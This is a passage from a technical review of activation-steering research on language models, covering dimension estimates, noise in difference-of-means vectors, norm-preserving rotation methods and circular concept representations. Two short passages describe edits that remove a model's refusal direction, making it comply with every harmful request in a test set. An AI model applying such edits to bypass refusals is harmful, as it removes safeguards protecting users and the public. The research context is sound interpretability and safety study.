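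Their explanation is that activations for the same word cluster together. Suppose that N activations come from n different words in equal numbers, so that each word has N/n of them, and let k be the rank of the farther neighbour in GRIDE's ratio (2j in the formula above). If k is less than N/n, both neighbours can be occurrences of the same word, and the estimate reflects how one word varies across contexts. If k/2 is at least N/n, both neighbours have to be other words, and the estimate reflects the variety of the vocabulary. The change from one to the other begins at

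$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

In the comparison of nouns and prepositions, N was 10,000 and k was 128, so the change occurs at about 78 words. There were 2,600 nouns, far above that number, and 43 prepositions, below it. The original comparison was therefore between the variety of the noun vocabulary and the variation of individual prepositions across contexts.

To test the formula, Osman and colleagues built eleven sets of 10,000 activations, covering from 1 to 10,000 different nouns, and ran GRIDE with k from 16 to 512. When they plotted the estimates against k divided by the number of activations per noun, the curves for all six values of k nearly coincided and rose where the formula predicts, with no fitted parameters. In the early and middle layers, an activation's nearest neighbours almost always belonged to the same word. In the last layers, the proportion that did fell to between 0.2 and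 0.4 for the most varied sets, still far above chance.

Uneven word frequencies complicate the dimension profiles measured on natural text. "The" makes up roughly one English word in twenty, so about 500 of 10,000 random passages end in it, while most other final words appear once or twice. A single estimate therefore mixes variation among activations for the same common word with differences between activations for rare words. The distinction matters for steering because a vector added at every token position has to work across words, and a low dimension measured within one word's cluster is little evidence of whether it will.

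Schulte and Rügamer make the more basic objection that the rise in the early layers cannot be a rise in the true dimension. A map is *Lipschitz* if it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor L. It sends every point within distance r of x to a point within distance Lr of x's image, so the region within Lr of the image contains at least as much probability as the region within r of x. In a set of D dimensions, the probability within distance r of a point shrinks as r to the power D. A Lipschitz map cannot make this probability shrink faster, so it cannot raise the dimension. The usual components of a neural network are Lipschitz, including self-attention when its inputs are bounded. Yet estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network that researchers have examined.

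The contradiction is weaker for language models. The theorem applies when each layer's activation is a function of the previous layer's activation, but a last token's activation also depends on the activations of earlier tokens. The theorem therefore limits the dimension of a whole passage's activations taken together, but not that of the last token's activations alone. For example, if every prompt ended in the same word, the last-token activations would all start at a single point, which has dimension zero, and would spread out as attention brought in information from the rest of the text.

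Schulte and Rügamer also prove that, under the strict definition, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations is zero. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension zero. The strict definition is therefore useless for comparing layers. Estimators can still measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance over a chosen range, but this doesn't establish that the activations lie on a smooth surface.

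Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. In simulations where they knew the true dimension, the estimators fell further below it as it increased, so the published values are better read as lower bounds. In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, they found that the estimates rose because near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios of their distances towards 1. Stretching all distances by the same factor would leave the ratios unchanged. The rise could happen if every activation gained a component perpendicular to those gained by the others, adding the same amount to every squared distance. Squared distances of 1 and 2 might become 101 and 102, and the ratio of the distances would fall from 1.41 to 1.005.

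The estimates also changed across layers in almost the same way as an entropy computed from the variances along the principal components. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that intrinsic-dimension profiles mostly reflect how variance spreads over linear directions. This would weaken a common argument for curved edits, that an intrinsic dimension of 10 or 20 means activations lie on a thin curved sheet. However, the similarity is only in how the two measures change across layers, and it does not explain why the estimates are so low. A low estimate from TwoNN or GRIDE is not enough to show that activations are curved, which requires direct evidence.

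### How much of a vector fits the activations

Suppose someone adds a vector that points in a completely random direction. How much of it lies in a subspace of k dimensions? If the whole space has d dimensions, you can choose d perpendicular axes so that the first k span the subspace. The squared components of a unit vector along all the axes add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The part inside the subspace therefore has an average squared length of k/d. For d = 4,096:

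| Subspace | Dimensions k | Share of squared length | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many dimensions as a high intrinsic-dimension estimate | 20 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Components that recover 99% of the loss for attention outputs | 1,602 | 39.1% | 63% |
| Components that recover 99% of the loss for the residual stream | 3,969 | 96.9% | 98% |

Wang and colleagues' measurements show that, for general text, almost any vector lies mostly in directions that residual-stream activations use. This rules out a single flat subspace of 20 dimensions, since 99.5% of a random vector's squared length would fall outside it. But if the activations form a smooth set with 20 coordinates, only 20 independent directions at each point keep a small edit on the set, and these directions differ from point to point. Adding even a small random vector would then move an activation off the set, although the vector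 lies almost wholly within the span of all the activations.

The mismatch leaves many directions unused in sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. Training normally starts from random directions, and Wang and colleagues found that 87% of the directions in a million-direction autoencoder never became active on 10 million tokens. The figure fell below 1% when they started from directions inside the leading subspace and also changed the optimiser. This result concerns training and does not show that steering would improve as much.

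Steering vectors are not random, though. A difference of means is a weighted sum of natural activations, so it lies within their span. A vector trained by gradient descent may lie outside that span, yet trained vectors did much better than differences of means in Xu and colleagues' comparison. Staying within the span is therefore not enough to make a good edit.

### Noise from the examples

A difference of means also contains an error that depends on which examples the researcher happened to choose. If the two sets contain n₊ and n₋ independent examples, with covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋, the expected squared length of this error is

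$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\text{error}\|^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-}{n_-}.$$

The trace of a covariance matrix is the total variance over all directions, so the model's width affects it only through the variance in each direction. A thousand directions with a variance of 1 each contribute as much total noise as ten directions with a variance of 100 each, but in the second case the error is concentrated in fewer directions and is larger along each.

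Suppose the true means of the two sets differ by a vector of length √V/5, where V is the total variance in each set. The squared length of this vector is V/25. With 50 examples per set, the expected squared error of the estimated vector is 2V/50, which is also V/25, and the estimate typically points about 45 degrees away from the true vector. With 500 examples per set, the angle falls to about 18 degrees.

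This error is mostly leftover content from the prompts. If the positive examples mention food more often, the vector will push slightly towards food, and raising the strength α will increase that push. With matched pairs, the error depends on the variance of the differences divided by the number of pairs, which can be much smaller because the shared content cancels. Turner and colleagues' early demonstrations used a single pair, so they did no averaging.

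### Projecting a steering vector onto the leading directions

If much of the noise in a steering vector lies outside the directions where activations vary most, removing the vector's components outside those directions should make it cleaner. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* to models that keep checking and reconsidering an answer long after they have found it. Their "manifold" is a flat subspace spanned by the leading principal components of their example activations. They project the difference of means onto this subspace and rescale the result to length 1.

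They took their examples from maths questions. One set contained questions on which all five of a model's responses ran past 16,000 tokens and contained many words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The other contained questions that the model always answered in under 1,000 tokens without such words. They kept 500 of each. With r as the resulting unit vector, the edit at every layer and token position was

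$$y = x - \alpha\, r\,(r^\top x).$$

In four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the projected vector shortened responses considerably. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used 71% fewer tokens on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 77.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 42% fewer on the harder MATH500, with accuracy almost unchanged. The vectors came only from maths, yet they also shortened answers to coding and science questions by 12 to 27%. This is good evidence that an edit can transfer across subjects. It does not show that projection is the reason, because the main results compare the method with two other ways of shortening responses, not with the unprojected vector.

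Huang and colleagues' direct comparison for overthinking uses the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500. With the unprojected vector, the number of tokens fell at first, then levelled off, and rose again once α passed 1.5. With the projected vector, it kept falling. They attribute the difference to noise outside the leading subspace, whose expected squared length they derive as

$$\mathrm{tr}\big((I-P)\,\Sigma_{\text{noise}}\big), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{noise}} = \frac{C}{n_+} + \frac{C}{n_-},$$

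where P projects onto the leading components and C is the covariance of the activations.

Judging by Huang and colleagues' own figures, this noise is too small to be the explanation. They report that the first ten components contain over 70% of the variance. The noise has the same covariance as the activations up to a constant factor, so over 70% of it also lies in those ten components, and projecting onto them doesn't remove it. Keeping only ten components would therefore remove less than 30% of the expected squared noise. Raising the number of examples per set from 100 to 143 would reduce it as much. Huang and colleagues had collected 500 examples per set but computed the vector from a sample of 100 per set, before removing outliers. Using all 500 would have cut the expected squared noise by about 80%.

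The edit formula suggests another explanation for the rebound. The edit multiplies the activation's component along r by (1 − α), so the component disappears at α = 1, has the opposite sign above that, and is back to its original size at α = 2. Even an unprojected vector without any noise might therefore stop working at high strength. The same α can also produce edits of different sizes, because x tends to have a larger component along a vector that lies in high-variance directions. Huang and colleagues use strengths of only 0.3 to 0.7 with the projected vector in their main tests. A fairer comparison would match the average size of the edits and then measure the length and accuracy of the responses.

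Another problem is that the two sets of example activations come from different positions. Those for overthinking come from the word "wait" in the middle of a response, while those for concise reasoning come from the end of the prompt. The difference of means therefore includes the difference between those positions. Projection cannot remove it, because Huang and colleagues compute the principal components from both sets together, so any large difference between the sets, intended or not, adds to the variance and pulls the leading components towards it.

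The paper does report a gain on another behaviour, refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing a projected refusal direction made the model comply with every harmful request in a standard test set, compared with 74% for the unprojected direction at α = 2. Together, the two results suggest that projection can improve a vector, even if noise reduction is not the main reason.

Projection can also remove the wanted direction if that direction has little variance. Wang and colleagues measured the loss and found that low-variance directions can matter to the output, and a projection onto ten components discards nearly all of them. The risk is greatest when the components come from general text, where a behaviour such as refusal may account for very little of the variation. Components computed from examples that differ in the behaviour are safer, but the subspace then depends on the same narrow set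 of prompts as the vector. Collecting more and better-matched examples reduces the noise in every direction and doesn't require guessing which directions the model uses.

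## Whether activation norms are constant, and edits that preserve them

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes both its direction and its norm. Several recent methods change only the direction. They are based on the premise that direction carries an activation's meaning and that an edit should preserve the norm. One argument for this is that the normalisation step before each sublayer discards the norm. The other is the claim that activations at a given layer all have about the same norm. If so, they lie close to a sphere, and an edit that changes the norm moves them off it.

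For a steering vector s of length 1, the norm after an addition satisfies

$$\|x + \alpha s\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + 2\alpha\, s^\top x + \alpha^2.$$

Adding αs to an activation changes its norm by an amount that depends on the activation's starting norm and its angle to s. The same α can lengthen one activation by half, barely change the length of another, and shorten a third that points away from s.

### Rotating an activation towards a direction

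You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, replace the addition with a rotation. They compute the usual difference of means, scale it to length 1, and turn the activation towards it along the shortest arc on the sphere:

$$y = \|x\|\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|} + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\, s\right), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{s^\top x}{\|x\|}.$$

Here θ is the angle between the activation and s, and t is the fraction of that angle to remove. The edit shrinks the angle to (1 − t)θ and preserves the norm. At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the activation points along s.

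To see how this differs from addition, take two activations with norms 10 and 20, each with a cosine of 0.1 to s (an angle of about 84 degrees), and add 5s to both. The shorter one has a component of 1 along s, which becomes 6, and a component of 9.95 at right angles to s, which stays the same. The longer one has components of 2 and 19.9, and the first becomes 7. The new cosines are

$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2 + 9.95^2}} \approx 0.52, \qquad \frac{7}{\sqrt{7^2 + 19.9^2}} \approx 0.33.$$

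So the effect of adding a vector depends on the activation's norm. The same vector turns the shorter activation by about 25 degrees and the longer one by about 14. Bringing the longer one to 0.52 would require adding 10s, while a rotation with t = 0.3 brings both to 0.52.

You and colleagues also use a gate that sets t separately for each token. If c is the activation's cosine to s, the gate computes

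$$\delta = -\tanh(\kappa c),$$

which is close to 1 for activations that point away from s and close to −1 for those that point towards it. Below a threshold β the activation stays as it is, and above it t grows with δ. The effect can be drastic. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) re-tests the method with κ = 20 and β = −0.15, and with these values the gate leaves alone every activation whose cosine to s exceeds about 0.008. It would not rotate either activation in the example above.

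The main test uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average of three multiple-choice scores was 38.2% without an edit, 40.5% with contrastive activation addition and 53.2% with gated rotation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 39.2%, 43.2% and 51.6%. The models also wrote free answers, which were scored by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative. Gated rotation raised this product from 48.2% to 54.6% in Llama and from 74.4% to 77.8% in Qwen. The gain in Llama came entirely from informativeness, since truthfulness was 82.3% before and 82.1% after.

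You and colleagues attribute the weaker results of addition to a trade-off inherent in changing the norm. Their results only partly fit this explanation, since addition lowered the product in Qwen, to 68.0%, but raised it slightly in Llama, to 49.7%. They also compare a gated rotation with an ungated addition, so the gate could account for much of the difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that some of its own results with the gated rotation similarly mix the effects of the gate and the rotation, and it includes no run without the gate. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) provides a better-controlled comparison, in which a norm-preserving rotation scored higher on harmful prompts than a matched additive update, giving some support for rotation in one application.

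### Rotation in a fixed plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within one plane, which they choose in advance and use for every token and layer. Its first axis b₁ is a difference of means, in their main experiments between harmful and harmless requests. To get the second, b₂, they compute that difference at every layer, find the leading principal component of the results, and take the part of it at right angles to b₁. If P projects onto the plane, rotating an activation to the angle φ gives

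$$y = x - Px + \|Px\|\,(\cos\varphi\; b_1 + \sin\varphi\; b_2).$$

The rotation changes only the part of the activation inside the plane and preserves that part's length, so the activation's norm stays the same. An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁.

This changes the activation less than rotating it all the way towards s, because the cosine with b₁ cannot exceed ‖Px‖/‖x‖. If an activation of norm 10 has components of 1 and 2 along the two axes, its length within the plane is √5, and no choice of φ can raise the cosine above about 0.22. That may be one reason the method does little damage. Vu and Nguyen tested angles every 10 degrees around the circle, on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models went from refusing to complying and back, while accuracy on small versions of six standard benchmarks mostly stayed near its original level. The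 main exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which lost accuracy between 160 and 280 degrees. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, even though every edit preserved the norm.

Vu and Nguyen rotate the output of each normalisation layer, which is the input to the next sublayer. The rotation affects the residual stream only through what the sublayers then add to it. Whether residual-stream norms are constant therefore matters little for this method, but much more for methods that edit the stream itself. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) also preserves norms, but it edits only selected layers.

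### A direction that depends on the activation

The method of You and colleagues turns every activation towards the same point on the sphere. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) let the destination vary between activations. They scale all example activations to length 1, which gives one cloud of points for the undesired behaviour and another for the desired one. They then look for the random motion that carries the first cloud into the second while staying as close as possible to undirected diffusion over the sphere. This motion is called a *Schrödinger bridge*.

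In practice, the method solves a version of this problem for the example points and uses the solution to weight them. At an activation x, now also of length 1, the direction of the edit is

$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i^{+}\,\log_x(h_i^{+}) \;-\; \sum_j w_j^{-}\,\log_x(h_j^{-}).$$

The h are the examples, and log_x(h) is the arrow at x that points along the sphere towards h, with a length equal to the angle between them. The formula thus pulls the activation towards desired examples and pushes it away from undesired ones. Both sets of weights depend on x. The edit takes ten short steps,

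$$x_{k+1} = \cos\Delta\; x_k + \sin\Delta\; \frac{v(x_k)}{\|v(x_k)\|},$$

recomputing v each time, and then restores the original norm. A second factor shortens the steps for activations that already point in the desired direction.

Dalili and colleagues compared this method with seven others on four models without instruction tuning. For TruthfulQA, they counted the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative:

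| Model | No edit | Addition | Spherical Steering | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 61.4 | 69.7 |

The bridge has the highest score in every row, but its lead over the next-best method, which is sometimes not listed here, can be as small as 0.3 or 0.5 points. Spherical Steering scores higher than plain addition only in Llama. Its answers were truthful more often than addition's in all four models, but they were also less informative, so it seems to steer more strongly rather than more precisely. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Spherical Steering, because Dalili and colleagues tried several strengths for addition but used published settings for methods without a comparable strength parameter.

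Preserving the norm did not guarantee fluent text either. When the goal was to make Qwen less toxic, Spherical Steering raised perplexity from 22 to 68, while addition raised it only to 28. Perplexity here is the exponential of GPT-2-XL's average loss per token on the generated text. In Falcon the order reversed, and perplexity was 22 with Spherical Steering's rotation and 76 with addition.

Two of the ablations concern the sphere, and both start from a version of the method with a gate that weakens or switches off steering for unfamiliar prompts. Replacing distances along the sphere with straight-line distances lowered Llama's score on TruthfulQA only from 63.6% to 61.5%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 1 point. But accuracy on the maths problems of GSM8K fell from 49.5% to 15.1%. Dalili and colleagues infer that the gate, which also used the straight-line distances, weakened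 the edit much less on these problems. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 61.6%. Removing the gate lowered GSM8K accuracy to 0.6% and MMLU accuracy to 44.4%. An edit made for truthfulness can therefore greatly reduce a model's accuracy on maths problems even if it preserves the norm of every activation it edits.

### Norms grow from layer to layer

Norms can vary between layers or between tokens at the same layer, but only variation between tokens is a reason to rotate activations instead of adding a vector to them. Norms clearly differ between layers. Vu and Nguyen describe the growth in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as exponential, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) also finds that norms rise with depth.

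A residual stream doesn't have to grow this fast. If every sublayer wrote a vector of length a at right angles to the stream, the norm after n sublayers would be

$$\sqrt{\|x_0\|^2 + n a^2},$$

where x₀ is the embedding. Even if all the vectors pointed the same way, the norm would be no more than ‖x₀‖ + na. Exponential growth therefore means that later sublayers write longer vectors. Normalisation gives every sublayer an input of about the same size, up to the learned gain, so most of the increase has to come from the weights or from directions in the input to which they respond more strongly.

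A steering strength α that works at layer 10 is usually too weak at layer 25, where activation norms are larger. Vu and Nguyen cite this as a reason to prefer rotation to adding a vector. But setting α to a fixed fraction of the average norm at each layer also solves the problem, while still adding the same vector to every token at that layer. Rotation has an advantage over this method only if norms differ between tokens at the same layer.

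### Norms at a single layer

How much variation should one expect? If the d entries of an activation were independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, its squared norm would have a coefficient of variation of √(2/d). The norm varies about half as much in relative terms, so its own coefficient of variation would be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{8192}} \approx 1.1\%$$

at d = 4,096. Pure noise in that many dimensions lies almost exactly on a sphere, so a tight norm would not by itself be a sign that the model uses one.

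Measured values are much higher. In a blog post about their paper, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) put the coefficient of variation at around 10 to 15% in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models. They conclude that the evidence does not support the sphere. Dalili and colleagues report 2.5 to 7.3% for their four models and conclude that norms concentrate tightly. The two groups measured different tokens on different texts:

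| Source | Tokens | Texts | Layers | Llama and Qwen | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalili and colleagues | Last token of a question with its answer | TruthfulQA | Layer 3 onwards | 0.5–8% | 5–13% (2B) |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Last token of the prompt | Ten collections | 75% depth | 6–9% | 53% (9B) |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Generated tokens | Ten collections | 75% depth | 11–16%; 90% in one base model | 21% (9B) |
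| Aparin and Gaintseva | All prompt tokens | Ten collections | 75% depth | 126–479% | 100% (9B) |

For Llama, most of the disagreement disappears when the texts match. On TruthfulQA alone, Aparin and Gaintseva find variation of 6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 8% in the base model. Dalili and colleagues' highest value for that base model after the first three layers is also 8%. On web text and news, the variation in the instruction-tuned model rises to about 13%. A single benchmark of short questions therefore makes norms look more uniform than they are in general use. Dalili and colleagues' sample is especially uniform because it contains about seven answers to each question.

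The Gemma measurements are harder to reconcile, because Gemma-2-9B-it has a coefficient of variation of 51% even on TruthfulQA, while Gemma-2-2B has at most 13%. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the high variation to Gemma's architecture, which also normalises each sublayer's output. But the smaller model belongs to the same family, so architecture alone can't explain the difference. The two measurements also differ in model size, instruction tuning and choice of token.

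A coefficient of variation of 10 or 15% can arise without anything unusual in the activations. In the previous section's example, ten of 4,096 directions shared 70% of the variance. Gaussian activations with that spectrum and a mean of zero would have norms with a coefficient of variation of about 16%, because so much of the squared norm depends on ten numbers.

The more norms vary, the more the effect of adding the same vector varies. In the earlier example, we added 5s to an activation of norm 10 with a cosine of 0.1 to s. If 10 is the average norm and norms vary by 12%, activations one standard deviation below and above the average end up with cosines of 0.56 and 0.48. If they vary by 53%, as in Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosines are 0.76 and 0.39. For Llama and Qwen, then, adding one vector is close to the same edit for most tokens as far as norm is concerned, and the starting angle matters more.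 An activation of norm 10 ends up with a cosine of 0.45 if it started at 0 and 0.58 if it started at 0.2.

### Massive activations at the first token

The first token largely accounts for the figures for all prompt tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a few entries that are vastly larger than the rest and tend to occur at particular tokens, often at the start of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva see the effect in the norms of the newer Llama and Qwen models. The first token's norm is an outlier, the norms vary less after a few more tokens, and during generation the average norm hardly changes from one position to the next in most of the instruction-tuned models. They describe the first token as an *attention sink*, a position to which many later tokens direct much of their attention.

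One such token can dominate the statistic. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, 99 with a norm of exactly 10 and the first with a norm of 300. The coefficient of variation is 224%, even though all but one of the activations lie on a sphere. A large value across all prompt tokens is therefore weak evidence that the remaining tokens do not lie on a sphere. The low values at the last token also do not establish that a single radius fits the whole prompt.

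Addition and rotation can also fail in opposite ways on the first token. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of norm 300 turns it by less than 1 degree, so steering by addition has almost no effect on the first token. Rotating the same activation by 25 degrees moves it a distance of 130, compared with about 4 for an activation of norm 10. If later tokens rely on the first one as a sink, rotating it could disturb them all. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the first token out, as Panickssery and colleagues did when they steered only the positions after the user's prompt.

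### Separating angle from norm

Aparin and Gaintseva's main experiments test whether concepts depend on activation norm and whether preserving the norm improves steering. They use seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: TruthfulQA, two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment, and one set of online comments labelled by toxicity.

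They first trained three linear probes for each model and dataset, one on the whole activation, one on the activation scaled to length 1, and one on the norm alone. On the shorter film reviews, the three probes reached 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across all models and datasets, scaling to length 1 changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and the norm alone gave 45 to 58%, where guessing would give about 50%.

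This result is less informative for the Llama and Qwen models. Dividing by norms that vary by only 6 to 9% at the last prompt token barely changes the data, so the first two probes could hardly have differed. Gemma-2-9B-it is a better test because its norms vary much more. The two probes agree there too, although neither does better than 75%. A linear probe on the norm alone can find only a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made activations either unusually long or unusually short. Still, there is good evidence that direction carries the information for these concepts.

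The steering experiments compare six edits, all using the same vector s from 256 pairs of examples, at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. All six move the activation within the plane that contains it and s:

| Edit | What every token has in common | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The added vector αs | Changes |
| Addition, then rescaling | The added vector, before rescaling | Preserved |
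| Matched addition | The final cosine γ | Changes |
| Rotation to a set cosine | The final cosine γ | Preserved |
| Rotation by a set angle | The angle turned | Preserved |
| Rotation with scaling | The final cosine γ | Multiplied by β |

The rotation to a set cosine is Aparin and Gaintseva's version of Spherical Steering. It has no gate, which makes the comparison with addition cleaner than the original one. Matched addition chooses α separately for each token. If the activation has norm r and cosine c to s, the value that brings the cosine to γ is

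$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right).$$

For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.52, this gives about 5 when r = 10, as in the example above, and about 10 when r = 20. Matched addition and rotation to the same cosine produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length, so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the norm.

At low and moderate strengths, the two methods did about equally well on most measures, and the blog post reports that rotation did better on the target task when γ was small. At high strengths, rotation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text much more than the other method did and lost more accuracy on MMLU. Preserving the norm therefore did harm at the strengths where its supporters expected it to protect the model.

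Two further comparisons suggest that preserving the norm is not the main thing that makes an edit good. Addition performed about the same with or without rescaling to restore the norm, though the blog post says that rescaling made the text worse. Rotation by a set angle and addition with rescaling both preserve the norm, but rotation raised perplexity far more at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to how the turn varies between tokens. The first token may also contribute, if the edits reached it, because rotation by a set angle turns it as far as any other token, while addition hardly turns it.

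Finally, they varied the norm directly. They rotated each activation to a cosine of γ and multiplied the result by β, trying values from 0.9 to 1.2. Perplexity is relative to the unedited model, and the task columns show the average change in percentage points:

| γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task, β = 1 | Task, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
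| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

At γ = 0.7, raising the norm by 20% cut perplexity by 45%, from 152 times its original value to 84 times. Perplexity fell in every run. (The table of wins lists 70 runs, though seven models, four datasets and two folds make 56.) In the 70-billion-parameter model, relative perplexity fell from 453 to 282. But a model is useless even at 84 times its original perplexity, and the task score is worse than at γ = 0.3. At 0.3, the model already shows most of the benefit, and raising the norm makes almost no difference. The experiment is good evidence that the original norm is not always best, but it gives little reason to tune the norm at usable strengths.

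In another test, they held both the norm and the cosine to s fixed and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) towards another direction. This raised perplexity by about 22% on average, and by 32 to 43% when the turn was towards a direction of high variance. Fixing the norm removes only one of the 4,096 dimensions in which an activation can vary, so it rules out very few of the ways an edit can go wrong.

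### Why norm matters although each layer removes it

The sublayer right after the edit receives the same input whether β is 1 or 1.2. But adding a given vector turns a longer activation less, so β affects how far later sublayers can turn the edited activation. Later sublayers write longer vectors, so the total turn can be considerable. Suppose the layers above the edit together write a vector at right angles to the edited activation, long enough to double its norm when β is 1. The final activation then has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the edited one. If β is 1.2 and the layers write the same vector, the cosine similarity is 0.57. The model's final normalisation removes the difference in length but keeps this difference in direction.

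Aparin and Gaintseva offer a different interpretation, in which the norm reflects how much information an activation can hold. They suggest that a strong rotation leaves too little room for the context, and that a larger norm makes more room. But multiplying by β scales the concept and the context equally, so it can't change the balance between them within the edited activation. Their idea works better if the context is compared with what later layers add. Rotating an activation from a cosine of 0.1 to 0.7 at constant norm shrinks the part perpendicular to s to 72% of its original size, so later layers add their outputs to a weakened copy of the context. With β = 1.2, that part is 86% of its original size. Matched addition leaves it at full size, which raises the norm by 39%, and this could be why matched addition is so much more stable than rotation.

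Another possible explanation is that the layers after the edit produce faulty output because they are responding to a direction that would rarely occur in ordinary text, and that this output counts for less when the activation is longer. Varying β at one layer cannot distinguish the two explanations. Both imply that the norm should matter more for edits early in the model, where more layers have yet to add their output, but Aparin and Gaintseva edited only at 75% depth.

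## Concepts represented along curves

Studies of single concepts give more direct evidence about whether activations lie on curves than measurements of dimension and norm, which cannot determine this. A researcher takes prompts that differ only in, for example, the day of the week, looks at how their activations are arranged, and then edits the activations to test whether the model relies on that arrangement. The best-known results are circles for weekdays and months, a helix for numbers, and a rippled curve for the number of characters on a line.

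### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for concepts represented along curves. If a concept fills a plane instead of a line, an autoencoder should need several similar directions to cover it. The researchers grouped the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Plots for other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Circles for days and months also appeared in Mistral 7B.

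To test whether models use the circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components of the day's activation to the point

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big),$$

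where α is the number of the day. Their edit moved the activation to a different day's point on this circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with the average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The result is impressive because the edit used only the new day's label and none of its activations. It stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

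A circle can exist without helping the model to calculate. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar sums by ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 to February. Patching the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Patching in the other direction produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month. The earlier experiment is compatible with this because it changed the day when the model had not yet added anything. The model seems to hold the input on the circle and do the arithmetic in another representation.

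Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle is continuous, because the activation for "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt this interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

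Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days also produced no activations in the gap between them. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's radius, not towards the other day. The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate points arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. But a concept with only seven values may be a poor test of continuity, and the result could be different for colours.

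### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent whole numbers. In GPT-J, the activations contained strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Their leading principal component also rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns, and a slower one with a period of 100, into a generalised helix:

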